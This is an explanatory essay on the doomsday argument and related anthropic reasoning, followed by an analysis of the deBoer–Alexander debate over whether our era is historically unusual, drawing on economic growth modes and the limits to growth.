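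Leslie was not persuaded that being born is evidence that many people will exist. A lottery player exists whether or not he wins, so he may infer from holding a ticket that the organisers gave out many. But Leslie argued that we did not exist as souls waiting for bodies, so a larger number of bodies could not have improved our chances of getting one. Kopf and colleagues concede that they have not proved the doomsday argument wrong. Their result depends on starting with the probability that a human history of a given length occurs, without assuming that you are in it. This seems to be what we estimate when we study asteroids and weapons, since we don't consider who will be born. Leslie could agree, however, and still deny that being born is evidence about how many other people there will be.

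Olum tries to settle the matter with a thought experiment. Many volunteers sit in separate waiting rooms while the experimenter tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she picks ten volunteers at random and puts them in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, she picks a thousand and puts them in rooms 1 to 1,000. If she picks you, you should be 99% confident that the coin landed tails, because you were a hundred times more likely to be picked if it did. If you then see that your room is one of the first ten, your confidence should return to 50%.

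Now suppose she had promised to include you however the coin fell. You then learn nothing about the coin from being picked, but finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms makes heads 99% likely. The doomsday argument treats our existence like this second case. Olum objects that the experimenter can't have promised everybody a place. If the coin falls tails, at least 990 of the thousand people are there by luck, and you have no reason to think you were promised a place.

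He adds that the doomsday argument would give us strange powers. Suppose a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, and the explosion would badly damage Earth without killing everyone. We resolve to settle other planets only if the star explodes. If settling them would multiply the total number of humans by a thousand, the argument lowers the chance of an explosion from 90% to about 0.9%. This holds even if the star has already exploded and the light has not yet reached us. Bostrom, who devised examples of this kind, thinks they are less damaging than they look, but they are a reason to want some way to avoid the argument's conclusion.

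### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom nevertheless rejects the self-indication assumption, because of what it implies when people don't know their birth rank. He imagines that by 2100, physicists have only two theories of the universe left, and the evidence supports them equally. One implies a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to do a simple experiment that will decide between the theories. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because under the self-indication assumption the second theory is already a trillion times more likely.

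The philosopher gives more weight to theories that predict more observers. Nothing cancels that weighting in this case, because we would need to know our rank among all observers in the universe, and we know only our rank among humans. By the same reasoning, we would be certain, without any astronomy, that the universe is infinite.

Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the two theories were equally plausible beforehand, but he suggests they might not have been. If a stranger asks you for a dollar and promises you ten tomorrow, you will probably refuse. You will also refuse if he promises ten million, so your trust in him must fall at least as fast as his promises grow. Perhaps our confidence in a theory should likewise fall as the universe it describes gets larger.

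Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, reply that cosmologists don't prefer small universes. Occam's razor is a rule against unnecessary assumptions, not against large amounts of matter. Olum's suggestion also fails if the theories agree about the size of the universe and disagree only about how crowded it is. In this version, the philosopher bets $10,000 against the physicists' $1,000 that the crowded theory is true. An experiment that misleads only one time in a million then shows that the theory is false. The philosopher, who started with odds of a trillion to one in its favor, still thinks it a million times more likely than its rival and happily makes the same bet again.

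The statistician Radford Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, thinks the philosopher may be right about crowding. His example is a theory, proposed by the astronomer L. S. Marochnik in 1983, that planets like ours form only in a narrow ring of the galaxy. If the ring contains 1% of the places where planets could otherwise form, and the theory initially seems as plausible as one with planets everywhere, the self-indication assumption lowers its odds to 1 to 100, because the theory implies fewer observers. If astronomers then find that the Sun lies in the ring, the odds rise by a factor of 100 and are even again.

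Leslie thought this result absurd, since the ring theory had made a correct prediction and its rival hadn't. Olum answers by imagining equal numbers of two kinds of galaxy, one with planets everywhere and one with planets only in the ring. Each kind contains half of all the ring planets, so living in the ring doesn't tell us which kind of galaxy we are in. This is right for galaxies, because both kinds exist. But only one of two rival theories is true, and the people described by the other never exist. The dispute is about whether we should reason about merely possible people as we would about real ones, and neither side has found a conclusive argument. Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, judges the arguments for the self-indication assumption flawed or inconclusive, while *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* maintains that anyone who rejects it must accept the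 doomsday argument and even stranger conclusions.

### A filter ahead of us

People who adopt the assumption to avoid the doomsday argument may still have reason to be pessimistic. We see no sign that any civilisation has spread across our galaxy, so something seems to stop lifeless planets from producing civilisations that spread that far. The economist Robin Hanson called this obstacle the Great Filter. It may lie behind us, for example if life hardly ever begins, or ahead of us, if civilisations usually destroy themselves.

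Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, pointed out that the self-indication assumption favours a late filter, one still ahead of us, a result Hanson reported in *Very Bad News*. Suppose that a million planets are suitable for life, and that on average only one produces a civilisation that spreads. If the filter comes early, about one civilisation reaches our stage. If it comes late, a million reach our stage and nearly all of them then fail. A late filter therefore puts a million times as many observers in our position, and the assumption raises the odds of a late filter by the same factor.

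The assumption cancels the original argument but not Grace's, because only one person has your birth rank, however many are born later, whereas the number of civilisations at our stage depends on where the filter lies.

Grace's conclusion needs more evidence than the doomsday argument does, and is easier to attack. *SIA won't doom you* objects that her argument ignores time. We know roughly how old the galaxy is, and an empty sky means less if few civilisations have had time to spread. The size of any early filter is also extremely uncertain. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* cites an estimate of how often life begins that is uncertain by more than 200 orders of magnitude. It also argues that Grace's conclusion is undermined by the possibility that we are living in a computer simulation. Advanced civilisations could simulate enormous numbers of people,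 and a principle that favours large numbers of observers will favour simulated ones too.

*Apocalypse Now?* describes another way for a doomsday argument to survive. It considers all the populations of observers in the universe together, and concludes that a preference for more observers in total gives no information about the size of our own population. Our low birth rank is then still evidence against a large one, and the paper estimates the risk of global catastrophe at about 0.2% a year, or 18% over a century. This result seems to depend on the prior. If the total number of observers is unrelated to how many each civilisation contains, smaller civilisations mean more civilisations, and so more people with birth ranks like ours. If the number of civilisations is fixed instead, the self-indication assumption cancels the effect as before.

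### Who counts as an observer?

Another objection is that the doomsday argument gives different answers depending on the reference class. Olum imagines that God creates ten humans in rooms 1 to 10 and tosses a coin. If it falls tails, he also creates 990 chimpanzees in rooms 11 to 1,000. You are one of the humans. If chimpanzees are in your reference class, you were much more likely to find yourself human if the coin fell heads, so you should be 99% confident of heads. If they are not, you should be 50% confident. Your estimate of how the coin fell would therefore depend on what chimpanzees' minds are like, even though you already know you are human.

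Neal shows that the choice of reference class doesn't affect the answer for anyone who also accepts the self-indication assumption. Adding 990 chimpanzees to the class makes tails a hundred times more likely at first, because more observers exist. But it also makes you a hundred times less likely to be human if the coin fell tails. The two factors cancel, so the answer is 50% whether or not chimpanzees count. People who reject the assumption need some other way to choose a class.

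Leslie thought we could choose any class that interested us and adjust the prior to suit it. Someone who wants to know about the future of two-armed humans can leave out any descendants with three arms. Bostrom replies that we often want to know about a single event that several classes bear on. Suppose you give humanity a 25% chance of dying out before 2100, and as long as there are people, some of them will know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA. You could treat yourself as a random human or as a random person who knows about Crick and Watson. The second group is much younger, so a long future would put you much nearer its beginning, which makes the argument gloomier even though the event is the same and you had only one prior for it.

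Some reference classes are clearly unsuitable. Bostrom excludes a class that contains rocks, and one that leaves out everyone born before you, which would make you expect the end within months. Many reasonable classes remain. He proposes considering moments of people's lives instead of whole lives, and letting the class vary between moments, depending partly on what the person knows at the time. He thinks the choice is partly subjective. The doomsday argument is then inconclusive, because it works only for people who choose to put early and late humans in the same class, and they don't have to make that choice.

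This treatment avoids both the doomsday argument and the presumptuous philosopher, but it makes a forecast depend on a choice of reference class that the facts do not determine. Bostrom compares this choice to choosing a prior. Neal objects that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, whereas a reference class expresses, if anything, an ethical judgement about who is like us. He finds it unreasonable for such a judgement to change our estimate of the chance that people will settle the galaxy. The objection seems right, at least for anyone using the argument to make predictions.

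### Nobody drew us from an urn

The urn calculation depends on the ball having been drawn at random. No such process assigned people to their places in history. Sober, who thinks Gott's random-moment claim needs evidence, made the same objection to Leslie's premise in 2003.

The philosopher John Norton made a more general criticism in 2010. He argued that a probability can't distinguish having no evidence for something from having evidence against it. If you spread your probability evenly over 200 trillion birth ranks, each gets almost none, so your ignorance about your rank turns into near certainty that it isn't 117 billion. Norton thinks the doomsday argument gets its force from this arithmetic and has nothing to do with the future of humanity.

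Defenders, including Bostrom, reply that equal probabilities can express ignorance even when no random process is involved. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, by the statistician Brendon Brewer and colleagues, gives the example of a game show with a prize behind one of three doors. A contestant who knows nothing else should give each door a probability of one third, whether or not the producers placed the prize at random.

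This answers Sober's demand for a physical process, but the contestant doesn't know where the prize is, whereas you have known roughly when you were born for as long as you have been able to think about it. Bostrom therefore looked for a realistic situation in which you wouldn't know your birth rank but would know everything else that matters. Suppose scientists report that there are a million other intelligent species. You no longer know your rank among all observers. If they later find that we are alone, you learn your rank again, and it seems that you should update on it as the doomsday argument requires.

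Bostrom found that the example fails. Even while you believed in the other species, you knew your place within your own, so you could reasonably have been unsure which species came first while giving no probability to being a much later human. He concedes that people who don't already find the premise convincing need not accept it until someone describes a better case. This objection is weaker than Sober's or Norton's but harder to answer.

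### Two ways to use everything you know

Neal wants to avoid reference classes entirely. He recommends taking into account that *somebody* exists with all your memories, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher, but not that this person is you. He calls the method *full non-indexical conditioning*, because philosophers call information about who, where or when you are "indexical".

Your memories include your birth rank k, so only the person born at that rank could have them. Let ε be the tiny probability that this person would have all your other memories too. The likelihood is then

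P(someone has your memories | N) = ε if N ≥ k, and 0 if N < k

The size of the total makes no difference as long as it is at least k. Both totals in the standard example are, so the probability of the smaller one stays at 10%. Neal gets the same result as the self-indication assumption, but without treating anyone as a random draw. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* notes that his method cancels Leslie's version of the argument, but that it is less clear whether it cancels Gott's. Neal dismisses Gott's version as resting on an unsupported intuition.

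Neal's method has much the same drawback as the self-indication assumption. The more observers there are, the more likely it is that one of them has your memories, so the method also favours universes with more observers. Brewer and colleagues imagine a woman called Alice who has spent her whole life in a prison cell. She begins with no idea, even to the nearest power of ten, how often life arises on suitable planets. Using Neal's method, she can become 99.9% sure from her own existence that it arises on more than one in a thousand of them. Grace's argument about the Great Filter also applies to Neal's method, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Katja Grace*, which summarises her thesis on the filter.

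Brewer and colleagues want to avoid this, so they multiply Neal's likelihood by the 1/N chance that Alice is the person drawn, a factor he left out. This brings back the doomsday argument, but Alice now learns very little about alien life from her own existence. She can conclude only that the universe is not so hostile that observers were unlikely to arise anywhere.

Neal thinks the factor must be wrong because of what it implies in other cases. In one, you are alone on the island of South Georgia, and an asteroid is about to hit the opposite side of the Earth. The shock wave will reach you last, so you will be the last human to die. If you are a random human, being the last one is more probable the fewer humans there have been, so you should begin to suspect that historians have exaggerated past populations.

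Brewer and colleagues accept this inference but think a strong prior would outweigh such a modest factor. They are right in this case. Comparing the usual estimate of 117 billion past births with the implausible idea that only 8 billion people have ever lived gives a factor of about 15 in favour of the lower number, but the world's graves, ruins and parish registers are far stronger evidence against it.

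We have no such records of the future, and there the factor can be enormous. Neal mentions a galactic civilisation with ten billion people around each of ten billion stars, which makes 10^20 people at any one time. The doomsday argument multiplies the odds of a total of 200 billion people, relative to that future, by at least 500 million. Someone who initially gave the smaller total one chance in a million would stay 99.9% confident of the larger total if it were 200 trillion, but would become 99.8% confident of the smaller total if the alternative were the galactic civilisation. So the factor is modest only when the rival totals are fairly close together, and a larger future needs a stronger prior in its favour to remain probable.

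### Can a larger class leave the answer unchanged?

Brewer and colleagues also claim to have solved the reference class problem. They say the choice of class makes no difference to the conclusions as long as the class is large enough to cover the question. Suppose Alice was born in Wales and knows nothing about countries' populations. If her class is everyone in Wales and the United States, the likelihood that she was born in Wales is the Welsh share of that class. If she first treats every possible share as equally likely, her birth in Wales raises the probability that Wales is the larger country from 1/2 to 3/4.

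She could instead use a class containing everyone in the United Kingdom and North America. The Welsh share of this larger class is the British share multiplied by the Welsh share of Britain:

Wales/total = UK/total × Wales/UK

If her beliefs about the two shares on the right are independent, the likelihood is still proportional to the Welsh share of the United Kingdom, so she learns the same thing about that share as she would if her class had been the United Kingdom alone.

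The doomsday argument concerns a total, however, and there the claim fails a simple test. Suppose you know that 200 quadrillion observers live on other planets, however long humanity lasts. If your class is all humans, your birth rank favours the smaller human total by a factor of 1,000. If your class is all observers, the two likelihoods are proportional to

1/(200 quadrillion + 200 billion) and 1/(200 quadrillion + 200 trillion)

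These differ by only 0.1%. With the first class, the argument gives a 99% probability that humanity will end at the smaller total, but with the second it gives 10%, even though both classes include every human.

The equations in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* allow for this. With the larger class, the likelihood is also multiplied by humanity's share of all observers. In this example, that share rises almost in proportion to the number of humans, which cancels the 1/N factor. The larger class would make no difference if humanity's share didn't depend on the total number of humans. That might happen if the same unknown causes made civilisations all short-lived or all long-lived, because a long human future would then also mean more aliens.

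Bostrom reached a similar result in 2002. If you know that half of all civilisations are small and half are large, your low birth rank gives you no reason to expect an early end, because it is offset by the fact that most observers live in large civilisations. If you don't know how many are small, your birth rank suggests that many are, and that ours may be one of them. So even someone who accepts the 1/N factor needs to know something about other civilisations before applying it to ours. The choice of reference class doesn't matter for Alice and the Welsh, but it can decide the outcome of the doomsday argument.

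### Extinction or transformation

Even if the argument is sound, it limits only the number of observers in a reference class, and a class can end without anybody dying early. Bostrom lists some alternatives to early extinction. The population might shrink and survive for a very long time, as Carter also suggests. Or people might change themselves so much that their descendants belong to a different reference class. In that case, the argument would show only that this change is likely to come before vastly more humans have been born.

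Leslie thought this possibility mattered little for the next few centuries because he saw little chance that people would soon transfer human thought to machines that anyone would call human. Bostrom replied in 2002 that many people who had thought seriously about machine intelligence expected it to reach human level before 2050.

How much this matters for a forecast depends on whether the successors count as part of the reference class. Suppose you start with a 10% chance that there will be 200 billion humans in total, made up of a 2% chance of extinction and an 8% chance that people turn into something else, whose numbers then grow into the trillions. If the successors are outside the class, both outcomes give the same total, so your birth rank is equally likely under either. Taking your birth rank into account then raises both probabilities by the same factor, to about 20% for extinction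 and 79% for transformation.

If the reference class includes our successors, transformation is one way to reach the larger total, and only extinction leads to the smaller one. The odds of extinction then rise from 2:98 to 2,000:98, a probability of 95%. Under the doomsday argument, a person with the same evidence about every danger should therefore put the chance of extinction at 20% or 95%, depending on whether our successors count as observers like us. Under Neal's method, it stays at 2% in both cases.

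## How unusual is the present by measures we can check?

The doomsday argument compares us with people who may never be born. In 2024 deBoer and Alexander argued about how important our time is using figures that anyone can look up, such as the age of our species, the number of people who have lived and the growth of the world economy.

### One lifetime in 300,000 years

DeBoer argued against the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who expects AI to bring about the most consequential revolution in human history. He assumed that our species has existed for 250,000 years and, conservatively, will last another 50,000. If Harari lives to 100, his life will cover 0.033% of those 300,000 years (deBoer wrote 0.33%, an error Alexander noticed). DeBoer asked how likely it is that such a short period overlaps with the most important period in human history, or even with a particularly important one.

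The correction helps deBoer's argument, but his calculation also treats the important period as a single moment. A century-long period overlaps with any 100-year life that begins during it or in the century before it, which doubles the chance of overlap to 0.067%. There may also be more than one important period. If the 300,000 years contain thirty important centuries, scattered at random, a 100-year life has about a 2% chance of overlapping with at least one. Living in a particularly important period is therefore much less surprising than living in the most important one.

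DeBoer's other premise is that people tend to overrate the importance of their own times. This would make their testimony about those times less reliable, but it wouldn't change how often important events happen.

Alexander tested the idea that important events are spread evenly over the years by looking at when past ones happened. He thinks humanity came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly dismissed a warning of incoming American missiles as a false alarm. He also thinks the present climate shock is the biggest in our species' history. Both fall within the lifetime of deBoer, who was born in the early 1980s. If such events were spread evenly over 300,000 years, each would have had about a 0.014% chance of falling within his lifetime.

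These examples are weaker than they look, because Alexander chose them knowing their dates. He also concedes that the climate changed more in the Eemian period, about 130,000 years ago, although that change took several thousand years. But the nuclear example is enough to make his point. Nobody could have come close to nuclear war in the Stone Age, so it is wrong to assume that this danger is spread evenly over the years.

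### Years, people and progress

Alexander's alternative, loosely adapted from Ord, is to count years for asteroid strikes, people for great playwrights, and technical and economic progress for new weapons or technological revolutions. He estimates how much of each measure has fallen within deBoer's lifetime.

| What we count | Share within deBoer's lifetime |
|---|---|
| Calendar years (for a full 100-year life) | 0.03% |
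| People (share of all humans who are alive now) | 7% |
| Growth in yearly world output, in dollars | 66% |
| Growth in yearly world output, in doublings | 20% |
| Growth in productivity, in absolute terms | 35% |
| Growth in productivity, in proportional terms | 15% |

The two figures for world output come from the same data. Alexander assumes that yearly output, adjusted for inflation, has risen from about $40 trillion at deBoer's birth to $120 trillion, so two thirds of the present total has been added since then. But counting dollars makes recent progress look too important. In his example, farming might have raised a harvest from 10 bushels to 100, while a new tractor raises it from 10,000 to 10,100. The tractor adds more bushels, but it isn't the greater advance. Alexander therefore prefers to measure proportional growth, which gives every doubling the same weight.

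The productivity figures are for total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Alexander read them off a graph and used them to settle on a 15% chance that the greatest single advance so far came within deBoer's lifetime.

Measured by the share of all people born so far who are still alive, the present is more unusual than any earlier time. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) puts the population in July 2026 at 8.3 billion, based on United Nations projections. Adding four years of births to the Population Reference Bureau's count gives about 117.5 billion people ever born, so 7.1% of them are alive today. The share was 1.2% in 1850 and 1.6% in 1900, and the Bureau expects it to reach 8.1% in 2050.

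The 7% figure is for a single moment, but deBoer asked about a lifetime. Alexander suggests in a footnote that about 10% would be closer for a whole life. By the Bureau's figures, a life from 1950 to 2050 will overlap with the lives of about 13% of all the people born by 2050. The figure is 7% for a life from 1850 to 1950 and 5% for one from 1750 to 1850. All of these depend on guesses about prehistory. *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) reports estimates of the world population in 10,000 BC ranging from 1 million to 20 million, and its author could not reproduce the Bureau's total.

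These measures all concern when things happen or how fast they change. They don't measure whether people alive at such a time have an unusual influence over the long-term future.

### How often has the world economy doubled?

Alexander's figure of 20% depends on how far back we count growth. A rise from $40 trillion to $120 trillion is a tripling, or about 1.6 doublings. If that is a fifth of all growth, the world economy has doubled only about eight times in all of history.

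Output has doubled more often than that. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists nine doublings between the year 0 and 1995, and output has roughly doubled once more since then. The first doubling took a thousand years and the second about 600, while the one that ended in 1975 took 15. Alexander's 20% would be right if we started counting in about 1570, but counting from the year 0 gives 16%.

For earlier periods, the usual source is Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which uses estimates of world output going back two million years. For most of that time, people lived near subsistence, so output rose roughly in line with population. Hanson found that the whole series fits a sequence of *growth modes*, long periods in which output doubles at a steady pace until a faster kind of growth takes over.

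| Growth mode | Time for output to double | When it became the largest | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | about 2 million BC | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 7.5 |
| Transition to industry | 58 years | 1730 | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | at least 6.3 |

Our species arrived late in the hunting period and lived through only about one of its 8.7 doublings. Adding the doublings in the later modes, and one more since Hanson's data end, gives about 19 in the history of *Homo sapiens*. The 1.6 doublings in deBoer's lifetime are about 8% of these, which is less than half of Alexander's figure and happens to be close to the figure for people. Alexander's 15% from productivity probably has the same defect, since economists have good productivity statistics only for recent times.

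The 8% figure may also be too low, because doublings may be a poor way to count inventions. They give a slow rise in the number of hunters as much weight as the invention of the steam engine, the railway and the telegraph. Holden Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* uses a cruder measure, the number of pages given to each period in *Asimov's Chronology of Science and Discovery*, a history of important inventions and discoveries that starts four million years ago. The period after 1500 takes up 553 of the book's 654 pages, or 85%, but contains only about two fifths of the doublings. Karnofsky accepts that such books may favour the recent past. Even after a large adjustment for this, inventions would still be more concentrated in recent times than economic doublings are.

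A fair range for deBoer's lifetime is therefore roughly 8% to 20%. This range includes Alexander's 15%, and even its lower end is hundreds of times larger than 0.03%.

### From a share of the past to a forecast

Alexander, following Hanson, defines the *singularity* as an economic change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. There have been two such changes. He reasons that if each had a 15% chance of falling within a given lifetime, the chance of such a change in our lifetime is about 30%.

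Adding the two 15% chances gives an average of 0.3 revolutions per lifetime, which slightly overstates the chance of at least one. The chance that neither falls within a lifetime is 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%, so the chance of at least one is 28%, close enough to 30% that the difference hardly matters.

Much more importantly, these percentages describe the past. They are the chances that deBoer's lifetime would contain the agricultural or industrial revolution if we didn't know when those happened. But we know that both happened long before anyone now alive was born. Alexander says in a footnote that he ignores what we already know about the part of our lives that has passed, and that he thinks this changes his results by no more than a factor of two or three. With a factor of three, an estimate of 15% could mean anything from 5% to 45%.

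To say something about the future, we have to assume that revolutions will keep arriving at the same rate per doubling, and we also have to assume how fast the economy will grow. Two revolutions in 19 doublings make about one for every nine and a half. If they arrive at random at that rate, then over the next D doublings

chance of at least one revolution = 1 − e^(−2D/19)

According to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), the International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, after 3.5% in 2025. At 3.1% a year, output doubles about every 23 years. Over a lifetime of 80 years that starts now, different growth rates give these results:

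| Yearly growth | Doublings in 80 years | Chance of a revolution |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 3.5 | 31% |
| 2% | 2.3 | 21% |
| 1% | 1.1 | 11% |
| 0% | 0 | 0% |

The first row almost matches Alexander's 30%, but only because two differences cancel out. He overestimated the share of past growth in one lifetime, and he counted only the 1.6 doublings that deBoer has seen so far, while a full life at the present rate would include 3.5. The lower rows are also realistic. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to stop growing in the mid-2080s, and after that any further economic growth would have to come from higher output per person.

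A rate estimated from only two events is also very uncertain. The usual 95% range for the true average behind a count of two is about 0.24 to 7.2. With growth at 3.1%, the 31% becomes a range from 4% to 74%. That is precise enough to rule out deBoer's 0.03% as a sensible starting point for a technological revolution, but not to decide whether to start nearer 10% or nearer 50%.

Alexander checks his estimate by noting that the Industrial Revolution was only three or four lifetimes ago. The economy has doubled about seven times since 1765. At a rate of two revolutions per 19 doublings, there was a 48% chance of no further revolution in that time. The lack of another revolution is therefore no evidence against the estimate, and little evidence for it.

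Alexander counts people to judge whether an apocalypse in our lifetime would be an absurd coincidence. He concludes that it wouldn't be, because if the world ended tomorrow, 7% of everyone who had ever lived would have been right to expect the end within their lifetime. He recognizes that 7% isn't the chance of an apocalypse in our lifetime, since humanity might last for millions of years more, and says he doesn't know how to get that chance from the 7%. Calculating it requires a prior for the total number of people who will ever live. With the scale-free prior from earlier, the chance of an end within 80 years is 8% if we count births and 0.04% if we count years.

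### Is a new growth mode due?

Hanson's growth modes suggest a different forecast from the same history. A revolution might come whenever the economy has grown by a certain factor, rather than at random. Hanson suggests this might happen because some ways of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. A faster way of growing then starts as a small part of the economy, keeps doubling at its own rate, and eventually grows large enough to set the pace for everything else.

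Hunting and farming each lasted about eight doublings. Hanson estimated when the next mode would arrive if industry lasted as many doublings as one of the earlier modes. His simpler model, the one in the table, gave 1963, 2032 or 2066, depending on which earlier mode he used. His preferred model, which lets one mode blend gradually into the next, gave 1976 and 1996 by one way of counting and 2067 and 2075 by another. Farming grew more than 200 times as fast as hunting, and in this second model industry will eventually grow more than 100 times as fast as farming. A similar jump to the next mode would make the economy double about every two weeks.

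Several of these dates have already passed without a new mode. Hanson also tested his models by fitting them only to data from before 1900 and using them to predict growth in the twentieth century. Output rose by a factor of 37. The simpler model predicted a factor of 35, but the one he prefers predicted 22.

We can run a similar test on the years since Hanson wrote. His simpler model has output doubling every 15 years. In his preferred model, the industrial mode has a doubling time of 6.3 years and accounts for half of the economy's growth potential by 2020, which implies that output should have been doubling every 12 or 13 years by then. At the actual 2025 growth rate, output would take 20 years to double. Both models therefore predicted faster growth than the world has had, and the preferred model missed by more.

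The underlying data are also poor. Hanson admits this about the earliest periods in Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model*. A commenter in the forum thread *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* doubts that elaborate mathematics gives more insight into such figures than informal argument. Some researchers see continuous acceleration in the same history where Hanson sees a few sudden steps. He rejected the simplest curve of that kind because it fitted worse and reached infinity in 2004. He later wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century. That level of confidence seems about right for an extrapolation from two or three earlier cases. The growth modes are better evidence that the pace of growth can change suddenly than of when it will next do so.

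### Has progress already slowed?

DeBoer replied to Alexander mainly by disputing the idea that progress is steadily exponential. His *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe* relies on economist Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, which contrasts the century from 1870 to 1970 with the slower decades that followed. DeBoer argues that if progress has already slowed, it may well slow further.

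He illustrates the contrast with two American time travellers, one going from 1910 to 1960 and the other from 1960 to 2010. The first leaves a home that probably has no electricity, refrigerator or indoor plumbing, and finds all three almost everywhere. The share of households with a telephone has risen from 10% to 90%. The second finds better versions of things that were already common in 1960. DeBoer makes the same point by comparing two fifteen-year periods. The advance from the first iPhone to the iPhone 14 was smaller than the advance from Sputnik to the last Moon landing.

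Part of this contrast comes from the choice of measure. Once nearly every home has plumbing, the share of homes with plumbing can't rise much further. Infant mortality in deBoer's figures fell from 15% to 2.6% between 1910 and 1960, and then to 0.6% by 2010. The first fall was about six times as large as the second in absolute terms, but the proportional falls were fairly similar, by a factor of nearly six and then of more than four. The absolute fall is surely what matters to parents, and on that measure deBoer is right. But absolute growth in world output favours the present, so consistently using absolute terms places the period of greatest progress earlier for infant mortality than for output.

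Growth in world output has slowed too. Output doubled in the 15 years to 1975, took 20 years to double again, and has taken longer since. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth over the last half-century has fallen well behind the long-term trend of acceleration. Much of the slowdown is due to slower population growth. Doubling in 15 years means growing by 4.7% a year, and population growth peaked in that period at 2.3%, according to Our World in Data (2022). In 2026 output is growing by 3.1% and population by 0.8%, so output per person is growing by a little over 2% a year, about as fast as it was then.

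This doesn't refute Gordon, who wrote about the United States. Poor countries can grow quickly by adopting existing technology, but the richest have to wait for new technology. The world figures show only that the slowdown in total output isn't good evidence that invention has slowed everywhere.

If deBoer is right that growth will keep slowing, the forecast moves down the table from 31% towards 11% or less, but not back to 0.03%. A slowdown also may not last. In his study of long-run growth for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment, and concludes that nobody can be sure whether this one will.

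Gordon's history also creates a problem for deBoer's original argument. DeBoer holds that the century after 1870 changed human life immensely more than the decades since. If so, an exceptional century ended just over fifty years ago, and everyone now aged 57 or older, more than a billion people, was alive for part of it. By the method deBoer used against Harari, the chance that a life would overlap with that century was 0.067%. The method fails here because such centuries don't fall at random over 300,000 years.

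### Did people in 1810 have as much reason?

DeBoer also objects that, by Alexander's reasoning, people in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s had as much reason as we do to think their times were extraordinary. The dates in *Hyperbolic growth* allow a rough comparison. By the age of 43, someone born in 1815 had seen about half a doubling of world output, someone born in 1865 about one doubling, and someone born in 1915 about one and a half. DeBoer has seen about 1.6. Someone born in about 1940 saw the most, with 2.4 doublings by the same age.

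DeBoer is nearly right about the 1910s, though not about the 1810s, but this hardly counts against Alexander. At a rate of two revolutions per 19 doublings, each of these people had between a 5% and a 22% chance of living through a revolution by age 43, so none of them could have assumed or dismissed the possibility. And someone in the 1810s who thought the world was changing in a way it hadn't since farming began would have been correct.

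The objection does show that a prior of this kind gives no reason to rank our time above theirs. Alexander's belief that the present matters more has to rest on evidence about the present, and it does. In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), he gave a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 75% chance by 2045. He bases these estimates on what AI systems can already do, and could not have derived them from a count of years, people or doublings.

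In February 2026, DeBoer offered to settle the matter by betting Alexander that the American economy will remain basically normal until February 2029. The conditions, quoted in *zeshen's Shortform*, include unemployment of no more than 18% and inflation-adjusted output between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level. The IMF expects the American economy to grow by 2.3% this year, and at that rate it would take about 13 years to grow by 35%. Exceeding the upper limit within three years would require growth of more than 10% a year.

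DeBoer could win this bet even if Alexander's prior is right. At present growth rates, three years is only about an eighth of a doubling time, so the formula above gives a 1.4% chance of a revolution in that period. DeBoer wins only if all his conditions hold, and the economist Arnold Kling thinks the one about job losses in any single occupation may have been rash. Without it, Kling gives him about a 60% chance of winning. But in *AI and the Economy*, Kling expects many or all of the limits to be broken within six or eight years. A win for deBoer in 2029 would be evidence against forecasts of very rapid change, but only weak evidence about the rest of the century.

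### Growth cannot continue for 8,200 years

Whatever happens to AI, growth at today's pace has to be temporary. Karnofsky starts from growth of 2% a year, roughly the rate in the richest countries, which doubles an economy every 35 years. After 8,200 years,

1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

so the economy would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time without going faster than light. Each atom would have to support several economies as large as the whole world's today. Karnofsky also cites a calculation based on energy, in which growth of 2.3% a year in energy use would require the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

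Some readers objected that growth need not use more matter, since people can keep finding better ways to use what they have. Karnofsky's *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* is a longer reply to them, but the arithmetic of exponential growth is enough to answer much of the objection. If each atom could support a trillion times as much value as Karnofsky allows, growth of 2% a year would use up the extra room in about 1,400 years. To reject Karnofsky's conclusion, one has to believe that the value people can get from an atom has no limit, or an unimaginably high one.

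Karnofsky concludes that ours is likely to be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time, because only about 82 more can match its growth unless civilisation repeatedly collapses and grows back. If humanity lasts for another 250,000 years, as long as it has existed so far, its history will span 5,000 centuries, and fewer than 2% of them can grow as fast as this one. By this measure, the claim that we live in an ordinary period is false, even if AI never has dramatic effects. If deBoer is right and growth soon fades, the era of fast growth will be shorter and look even more exceptional.

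But the limit doesn't show that anything special will happen this century. Growth could fade gradually over thousands of years, end in a collapse, or become much faster and soon reach the limit. An economy that doubled every year could continue for at most about 250 years. If a collapse or acceleration must come within the next 82 centuries, and we know nothing about when, the chance that it comes in this one is about 1.2%.

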